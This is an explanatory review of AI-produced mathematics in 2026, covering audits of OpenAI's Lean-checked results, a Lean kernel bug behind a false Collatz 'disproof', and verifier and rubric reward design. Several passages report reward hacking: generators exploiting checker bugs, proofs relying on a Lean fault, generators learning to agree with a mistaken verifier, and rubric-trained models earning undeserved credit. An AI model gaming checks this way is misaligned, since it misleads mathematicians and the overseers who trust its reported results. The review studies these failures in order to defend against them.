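On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a Lean proof. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so a person needs to read only the statements, to judge whether they faithfully express the results. Kallel and El Louadi measured both parts of the released code and found 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1.

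But those few pages were hard to judge. They contained 218 custom definitions, many for notions that already had standard meanings. The statement of one result, about the difficulty of a problem in cryptography, used custom definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. A custom definition may have had no readers, unlike the widely read definitions in Mathlib. OpenAI's records listed the whole release as reviewed by AI agents. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the files longer.

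One result, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, soon led to a dispute. The conjecture held that, for a certain class of infinite groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in OpenAI's counterexample lacked a property that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted this, and others found an apparent error in the critique. The critique seemed to be machine-written and came from an institution that may have existed only as a website. Some people asked language models who was right. Four weeks later, no specialist had publicly settled the matter by reading the 223-line statement.

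Kallel and El Louadi think that reading the formal statement would not have been enough, because the critic objected to the steps that established the property. That seems wrong, since by their own account the statement requires the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel had already checked that the groups have the property, and only the statement and its definitions were still open to doubt.

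Later evidence favours OpenAI. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem, though few of the assessments covered a whole proof. It also cites a mathematician named Zhou, who separately found a different counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou's work confirms that the conjecture is false, but not OpenAI's stronger claim that there is an infinite family of counterexamples.

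Reviewers also made mistakes. One early audit wrongly reported an error in a different result because software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting text from the PDF. Without the bar, a probability of failure looked like a probability of success.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the manuscripts contained solutions or partial progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. Kallel and El Louadi had criticised the August release for leaving out how many problems the model had tried, which readers need to work out a success rate.

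About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had none. This is consistent with the case for formal checking, although three papers are a small sample.

A paper could come with Lean code even though Lean had not checked its main result. In his Xena Project post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that for around 38 of them (13%), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI never claimed that having Lean code meant the main result had been checked, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formal proofs were complete. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) count 162 machine-verified papers. The counts may differ because some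 include any Lean code and others include only finished proofs.

### When Lean checks a different proof

Even if the code proves the right theorem, it may not follow the written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

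Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. They do not claim that the paper's version is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma cannot assume that Lean has checked it. A developer who uses Lean's results to train a model to judge informal proofs has a similar problem, because a flawed proof of a true theorem could be labelled correct.

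They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. This limits what a single method can do across all possible texts, but it gives little indication of how often translators fail on ordinary papers.

### The false proof that Lean accepted

A checker is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of an unusual kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Three days after Kumar published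 it, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof. Its programmers had written it separately, and it did not have the same bug. But Kumar used a week-old version with a different bug, which the programmers had just fixed, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had copied this part of the official kernel and so had the same mistake, much as language models that judge the same answers can share errors.

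In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who works on a rival proof assistant, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Days later, an OpenAI security model found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can help, but not how often it will, because nobody had used these bugs in a published proof.

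In October, Lean began to ship with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them under close supervision, along with a formal proof that the kernel's rules can never lead to a contradiction. The software that turns this kernel into a running program could still contain bugs, so the developers made another version in a different programming language, which is unlikely to be affected by the same bugs.

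Bugs in a proof checker matter for training because a generator rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for exploiting them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an earlier fault in Lean that let a command report success without a full check. At least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on it. In a presentation, de Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors".

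### What an auditor should test

An auditor should start with the theorem's statement, because even a perfect check is of little use if the proof is of the wrong theorem. The auditor finds the main theorem in the code, compares it with the one in the paper, and then reads every definition it depends on. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had written the statement in Mathlib long before anyone had a proof. But it can be a large job. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Buzzard had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked some of the most intricate ones.

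Kallel and El Louadi list several things to look for, including custom definitions, a narrower range of objects than the original claim covers, and quantifiers in the wrong order. Their example of misordered quantifiers comes from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof shows that the density of spheres in a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r. In the formal version, the constant c can vary between arrangements of spheres, but the intended claim needs one constant that works for all of them.

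The auditor should test the statement as well as read it. Useful tests include working out what it claims in small cases, as with Goldbach at 20, trying to prove it false, and checking that some object meets all its conditions. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) recommends similar tests to its AI auditors, including trying special cases of definitions. Another good test is to derive known consequences. For the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland used the formal theorem to derive inequalities about ordinary whole numbers, which are easier to recognise as correct.

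The remaining tests concern the proof and are mostly mechanical. The auditor compiles the code from scratch, in a sandbox in case it is malicious. For the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The auditor then checks that the proof has no steps marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A tool called Comparator does much of this. The auditor gives it a file with the trusted statement, another with the submitted proof, and a list of permitted axioms, as shown on its Lean Reservoir page. The July bug could get past Comparator too, according to Lean's release note (2026), so the last step is to run an up-to-date second kernel.

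These tests find problems even in small projects. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website applied Buzzard's tests to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

### Whether a proof needs human understanding

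DeMillo and Lipton object to the whole approach. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing its proof, and that long mechanical proofs never go through this process because nobody reads them. Their new paper applies the argument to the October manuscripts. They say a company can now produce a proof for almost nothing, but judging its value still takes scarce human attention. A proof checker adds only one bit of information, whether the proof was accepted, and doesn't explain why the argument works. They conclude that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof. They suggest that a company pick one theorem and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it and take questions, instead of publishing hundreds of manuscripts.

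People have to supply the definitions that a proof checker uses. For example, Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. It holds for a cube but fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, where the total is 0. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula was about. A proof checker could have checked a proof of the formula under a given definition, but could not have chosen the definition.

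One reason to check proofs by machine is that human readers are unreliable. Referees spent years on the original proof of the Kepler conjecture and reportedly ended up only 99% certain of it. The formal version removed that doubt, although the order of its quantifiers later raised a different one. Lean's developers (2026) point to a theorem that the mathematician Peter Scholze had proved but still had small doubts about. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof in Lean, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it. *EconCSLib* (2026) argues on practical grounds that AI can write hundreds of thousands of lines of proof, even if it makes mistakes, while people read only the statements and definitions.

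Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, describes submitting a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it but could not say where the error was, and suggested writing it in Lean. When Fukui did, he could not complete one step. He had shown that certain polynomials were not squares of other polynomials, but the proof needed the stronger claim that they never take square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. The gap had been hidden in sixty pages of ordinary mathematics, and Fukui had to state the missing claim when he wrote the proof in Lean.

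The case for using machines to check whether a proof is valid is therefore much stronger. DeMillo and Lipton predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts that. A proof can also be useful even if nobody has read it. Many results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who wants to rely on them can now drop that assumption. DeMillo and Lipton reply that such results were valuable whether or not the hypothesis was true, which may be right about the ideas in them but doesn't help someone who needs the conclusion.

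Their point about attention is harder to answer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew dozens of volunteers overnight. Within a week they had a version about 150 times shorter, and others had proposed a joint project to write one that people could read. Fukui notes that this case cannot show whether the same files from an unknown author would have received as much attention. Most of the October manuscripts have not, and in mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had systematically run the basic tests on them. According to *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), Tao expects it to become normal for mathematics to have abundant proofs but too few people to verify, explain and absorb them.

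People may still want to understand proofs they didn't write. In December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space, and released two proofs. Lean had checked only one. The other used tools that Kim Morrison had helped to invent as a research mathematician. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted by this second proof, joked that without a Lean proof it might be nonsense, and invited people to try formalising it with their own AIs.

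## Training a model to find errors in informal proofs

More than half of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 had no Lean code, so somebody had to read them to check the proofs. Training a model by trial and error to write such proofs requires a verifier that can read a proof and find its mistakes.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

Rewarding a model for matching an answer key can also reward bad reasoning. For example, a pupil who "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Many proof tasks also have no final answer to compare with a key. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, only the reasoning can be graded. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

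Learning to solve problems does not seem to teach a model to check solutions. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 19,200 problems with an answer key, which raised its accuracy on a separate set of problems from 30.0% to 47.5%. But the share of proofs in which it correctly labeled every step as right or wrong barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%. Its scores on four other tests of checking fell slightly.

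### Teaching a verifier to find real faults

Shao's team at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier directly. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads and recent problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians scored a random sample of these proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to those with a fatal error or critical gap.

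The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives a score. It has no model solution to compare with, because an open problem would not have one. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

An exact match earns 1, a score that is off by half a point earns 0.5, and calling a worthless proof perfect earns 0.

This reward depends on the verifier's score but not on its reasons. Suppose a proof omits one case and the expert gives it 0.5. A verifier that also gives 0.5 gets the full reward, even if it overlooks the missing case and objects to a correct step instead. A generator that used its comments would then change the correct step and still leave out the missing case.

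The DeepSeek team closed this loophole with meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults a verifier reports are real and justify its score. Experts graded some of the verifier's analyses on this basis, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict their grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score justified by invented faults earned little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, those quality figures came from the meta-verifier, whose grades the verifier had been trained to raise.

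Later work gives this approach some independent support. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that was trained with a similar reward and accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. On proofs not used in training, this system clearly outscored GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting. The comparison covers the whole system, so it does not show how much of the gain came from meta-verification.

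### Rewarding the generator for admitting mistakes

The verifier's score can now serve as the reward for a generator. But Shao and colleagues noticed a problem with revision. Their generator could repair a proof once a separate verifier had pointed out the faults, yet when it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct. They therefore required a self-assessment with every proof and rewarded both parts:

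R = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A

P is the verifier's score for the proof. A is the reward for the self-assessment, which depends on how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's and on whether the reasons given in the self-assessment pass meta-verification. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of zero.

Suppose the format is valid and the reasons given are accurate wherever they earn credit. The generator then earns 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 for a correct proof that it marks as correct, and 0.24 for a failed proof that it marks as failed. It earns 0 for a failed proof that it marks as perfect, because P is 0 and the self-assessment is off by a full point. The generator therefore earns some reward for admitting failure, but far more for finding and fixing the faults before it finishes.

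These incentives reward honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a flaw in a proof, the generator gets a reward of 1 for marking the proof as perfect and only 0.76 for marking it as failed. The reward therefore trains the generator to agree with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong.

The formula also makes a self-score of 1 a weaker claim than it seems. Suppose 60% of a generator's proofs on some kind of problem pass, the rest fail completely, and it cannot tell which are which. Ignoring the grade for its reasons, it earns an average of 0.6 on the self-assessment if it gives every proof a 1, 0.5 if it gives every proof a 0.5, and 0.4 if it gives every proof a 0. Its best policy is therefore to give a proof a 1 whenever the proof is more likely than not to pass.

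The reward for self-assessment may not be essential. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, followed most of DeepSeek's reward design when they trained Nvidia's Nemotron model, but set the two weights to 1 and 0, which removed the reward for self-assessment. Their system still did well, as described below, though it had separate checks to catch errors the generator did not report.

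### Replacing the human labels

Because a verifier can become outdated as the generator improves, DeepSeek repeated the cycle several times. In each round, the team trained the verifier, then used its weights as the starting point for the generator. They then combined both skills in one model, which became the next round's verifier.

Each new verifier needed labels for the latest proofs. At first, experts labelled the proofs with help from the verifier, which analysed each proof several times and flagged possible faults. Judging a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the team then automated the judging too.

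The automatic procedure runs the verifier many times on each proof. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier reviews the analysis several times, and the analysis is confirmed if most of the reviews agree with it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets 1. Otherwise, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

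Suppose 3 of 20 analyses score a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that might be zero. If the meta-verifier confirms all three and the procedure requires only two confirmations, the label is 0, even though the other 17 analyses found no errors. The labels can therefore be more accurate than a typical verdict from the verifier that produced them, so they are useful for training the next one.

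In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao's team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but gives no error rate. A label of 1, which marks a proof as correct, is the most likely to be wrong. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw also get a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept them.

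### Searching with 64 proofs and 64 checks

For the hardest problems, the finished model both writes and checks proofs. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round of revision, it takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight analyses from its checks, preferring those that report faults. It writes one revised proof for each pair, or 512 in all, and adds them to the pool. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

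When a proof must pass all 64 checks, a verifier that only occasionally invents faults will still reject many correct proofs. If each check wrongly objected to a correct proof 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass. At 1%, about 53% would pass. A verifier with the 5% error rate would therefore be almost useless for this kind of search, even if its average scores closely matched those of experts.

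### Who graded the results

Human experts graded the main competition results, but the system's own models graded several of the other gains that the paper reports.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
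| 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024 | Higher scores with more rounds of revision | DeepSeek's verifier |

The Putnam result is especially strong because the best human contestant scored 90. Experts also graded the model on 60 olympiad-style problems, where it beat Google DeepMind's 2025 gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half. The expert grades are good evidence that the method produces real proofs. Their main weakness is that all three contests took place before DeepSeek released the model, so the problems and solutions were already public.

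The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek had trained its generator to score well with this verifier, while the rival models had not been trained that way. If the verifier had a bias or blind spot, only DeepSeek's model had been rewarded for exploiting it. The gains from revision have a similar problem, because the generator could learn to remove what the verifier flags and leave other faults.

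A live contest avoids both problems. At IMO 2026, the Nemotron system of Moshkov and colleagues used a search much like DeepSeek's. Three models wrote proofs, and two of them also checked proofs. The system accepted a proof only if it got full marks on all 16 checks. Official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, just above the gold-medal cutoff of 29. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

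Other systems had gone further by then. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at the same contest. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 the year before. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reports that a second Chinese company announced a perfect score. Models were also working on open research problems by then. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result in the October release used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

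In late 2026, the best models could solve every problem in an olympiad, but models were still worse than people at grading solutions. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad to make 48 flawed versions, each designed to lose particular points out of seven. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

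### Flaws that survive every check

Repeating a check works very well for flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. If a single check catches a flaw 10% of the time, and the checks are independent, the chance that the flaw survives all 64 is

0.9^64 ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1%

If a check catches the flaw only 1% of the time, the chance rises to 53%. If the verifier cannot detect the flaw at all, the flaw survives any number of checks.

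Even 0.1% adds up in a large search, since the system can write more than 8,000 proofs for one problem. Suppose 1,000 of them are wrong, with 950 containing a flaw that each check catches 10% of the time and 50 containing a flaw that the verifier cannot recognise. About one of the 950 would pass all 64 checks, along with the other 50. Nearly every wrong proof that passes would then have a flaw that more checks would not catch.

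There is evidence that this happens with research proofs. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, gave GPT-5.5 a set of 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. The model found 54% of the errors in one direct reading of each proof. Further readings found almost no more, even though an error counted as found if the model reported it in any reading, so the model tended to miss the same errors each time.

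Checking proofs with a different model may not help if it has the same weakness. After IMO 2026, Moshkov's team compared the official grades with those from their own verifier and from a separate jury of models. Both gave the system about 32 points, compared with the official 30, and all the extra points were on the two problems it had failed. The team attributes this to a blind spot shared by the models.

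That seems plausible, but the models' grading error was smaller than it sounds. The four solved problems account for 28 of the 32 points, so the models gave the two failed proofs a combined score of about four out of 14, while the official graders gave them two. The models scored the proofs too high, but they also found serious faults in both, and the totals imply that neither proof had passed every check.

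### Anchoring the judge

One way to reduce a verifier's blind spots is to train it on labels from a proof checker rather than from a language model's opinion. LeanPRM uses Lean as the checker. A Claude model writes a proof as a series of numbered sentences and pairs each sentence with a step of Lean code, without seeing whether the code works. Lean then checks the code. Sentences before the first failure count as correct, and the failing sentence and all later ones count as incorrect. Another model throws out cases where only the code was at fault, and checks that the sentences match the code when a proof succeeds. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without any human labelling.

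The verifier trained on this data reads only ordinary language, so it can check proofs that nobody has written in Lean. After training, a model with 4 billion parameters labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 new proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same model reached 60.3% after equally long training on PRM800K, an older collection of human labels. But the new proofs came from the same source as the training data, and the verifier was much less useful on olympiad proofs graded by people. When it chose among 16 attempts, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Large commercial models with no special training were considerably better at judging those proofs.

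One likely reason is that Lean's rejections make poor labels. Lean accepts a step only if the code proves it, but may reject a sound step because the code was badly written. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct. But of 60 steps that Lean had rejected for what seemed to be the two most common mathematical errors, it judged 26 to be sound. Steps labelled with these two errors stayed in the training data, so the verifier may have learned to reject some sound steps. Claude can be wrong too, and it was reviewing errors by other Claude models.

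Pseudo-formalisation relies on a language model to judge the proof but breaks the work into smaller pieces. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It then checks each module separately, assuming that any earlier results it uses are correct. A last step filters out reported faults that don't matter. The system can run the whole process several times and reject the proof if any run finds a serious fault.

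Barkallah and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an attempt at a problem from IMO 2024. The proof showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. Much later, it used this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, a reader can easily forget the exact wording of an earlier result. The rewritten version put that wording next to the argument that used it, and the verifier caught the mistake.

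On the 16 research proofs, one run of pseudo-formalisation found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct reading. The two methods' reports were correct about equally often. Repeated runs raised pseudo-formalisation's share to 71% but hardly improved direct reading. A larger test used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. With GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, pseudo-formalisation again did better, but both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

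The two approaches have different weaknesses. LeanPRM's labels come from outside the language model, so they could in principle correct a mistake that all language models make. But LeanPRM can only learn from proofs that a model can write in Lean, and 98% of its theorems came from two collections that consist largely of competition-style problems. Pseudo-formalisation can be used on any proof straight away, including research that Lean's libraries do not cover. But its verdicts still come from a language model, and the rewriting can alter the proof, for example by filling the gap that the verifier was meant to find. Barkallah's team adds a step that compares the two versions and repairs differences, but this step can also make mistakes.

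*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's judgment with formal checking in Lean. It splits a proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean, and counts Lean's result only if a model judges the translation faithful. The steps have to be small because Lean could otherwise prove the same conclusion by a different route and hide the error. On 350 olympiad-level proofs, this method found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 reading the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%.

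### Errors in published mathematics

Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. To test how many errors a model could find in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work that referees have not yet reviewed, he and his co-workers asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. This is sensible because a specific counterexample is usually much easier to check than a general complaint about an argument.

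Among 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, the model reported a major error, one that required reworking a central claim, in about 6%. It reported a minor error with a simple repair in another 30%. In 28%, the authors' intent was clear but the literal wording left a gap. The model found no counterexample in the remaining 36%.

For 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rate of major errors fell to 1.5%, and the share with no counterexample rose to 61%. Gehrunger thinks this is probably because some authors had already used AI to check their papers and fixed what it found. But he also notes that more of the recent papers were partly written by AI, and models may be worse at spotting errors in AI-generated arguments. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. Only two of the papers had major errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to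 5%.

This search looks for counterexamples to theorems, so it can't detect a flawed proof of a true theorem. The share of papers with seriously flawed proofs could therefore be well above 6%.

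## Scoring open-ended answers against written criteria

A proof is either valid or not, but a good reply to a patient with a lingering cough should name the warning signs, say when to see a doctor and avoid recommending useless drugs. If a verifier gives the whole reply one mark, it has to weigh all of these together, and it is hard to tell afterwards which part the verifier misjudged. A rubric, a list of weighted written criteria, splits the judgment into smaller ones.

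### How a rubric becomes a reward

Someone, often a language model, writes a separate rubric for each question before training starts. One for the cough question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names coughing up blood and breathlessness as reasons to seek urgent help | 5 |
| Says to see a doctor if the cough lasts more than three weeks | 3 |
| Asks whether the patient smokes | 2 |
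| Recommends antibiotics without an examination | −4 |

The verifier marks each criterion as met or not. The reply earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and of each fault it avoids, as a share of the total:

R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers the positive weights and the second the negative ones. The weights above add up to 14, ignoring the minus sign. A reply that meets the first two criteria and avoids the fault, but doesn't ask about smoking, earns (5 + 3 + 4)/14, or about 0.86.

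If the verifier wrongly marks the reply as asking about smoking, the reward rises to 1. GRPO compares replies to the same question, so a reply that does ask about smoking then has no advantage over this one.

### What a rubric adds to a single mark

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on medicine and science. The researchers gave OpenAI models about 40,000 questions with reference answers and had them write a rubric for each, with seven or eight criteria on average. In one example, a formula calculates a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate for a patient with dangerously acidic blood, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 for safety. The rubric listed both the formula and the smaller dose as essential. An error in a reference answer could become a criterion in the same way.

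The team then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the most successful version, the judge read the rubric and gave the whole answer a mark from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights. In the main baseline, the judge used the same scale without a rubric. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains. Writing a rubric for each question worked better than applying the same four generic criteria, such as being concise, to every question.

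A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Marks from a judge who sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
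| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points over plain marks, and the two together added twelve. The finer details of the rubric mattered less. In a related test, removing the criteria's importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes to list.

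The HealthBench gains call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the main test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because that test has an answer key.

### When the verifier misreads the rubric

Several of the same researchers later measured how much of the reward in this kind of training is undeserved. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on medical and science questions. The runs in each field differed only in the verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used as their judge, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

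The team measured the verifiers' errors by comparing their verdicts with the majority verdict of three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Verifier | Field | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% |

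These are shares of all the criteria judged, so the false positive rates, which count only unmet criteria, are higher.

The three reference judges never supplied a training reward, but they also make mistakes. On a 100-point measure of agreement with human experts, each scored between 79 and 81. The strong verifier scored 80, about the same as the judges used to check it, and the weak verifier scored 75 to 76.

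Mahmoud's team then tracked what training was teaching the generator. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three reference judges reject:

Exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if all three judges reject it. If the new credits have a total weight of 20 and all three judges reject new credits with a total weight of 13, the rate is 65%.

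With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger generators had the same problem in medicine, where models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak verifier showed about the same rise as the original model with 7 billion.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the generator isn't getting worse. Once the generator has learned to meet the easier criteria, it earns fewer new credits legitimately, so mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new ones. But HealthBench scores also fell late in training. With the weak verifier, the medical model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. By this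 measure, even training with the weak verifier improved on the original model, but it went on too long.

The team examined 53,447 undeserved credits and found three recurring mistakes, each of which could occur with the cough rubric:

- **Accepting part of a requirement (36%).** The reply mentions coughing up blood but not breathlessness, and gets credit for both.
- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** The reply says to see a doctor if the cough "persists", and gets credit for giving the three-week limit.
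- **Matching too loosely (29%).** The reply remarks that smoke irritates the lungs, and gets credit for asking whether the patient smokes.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The shares are approximate because language models described and sorted the cases. The verifier made the first mistake even though its instructions said that every part of a criterion must be met, so splitting compound criteria into separate ones should help.

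### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

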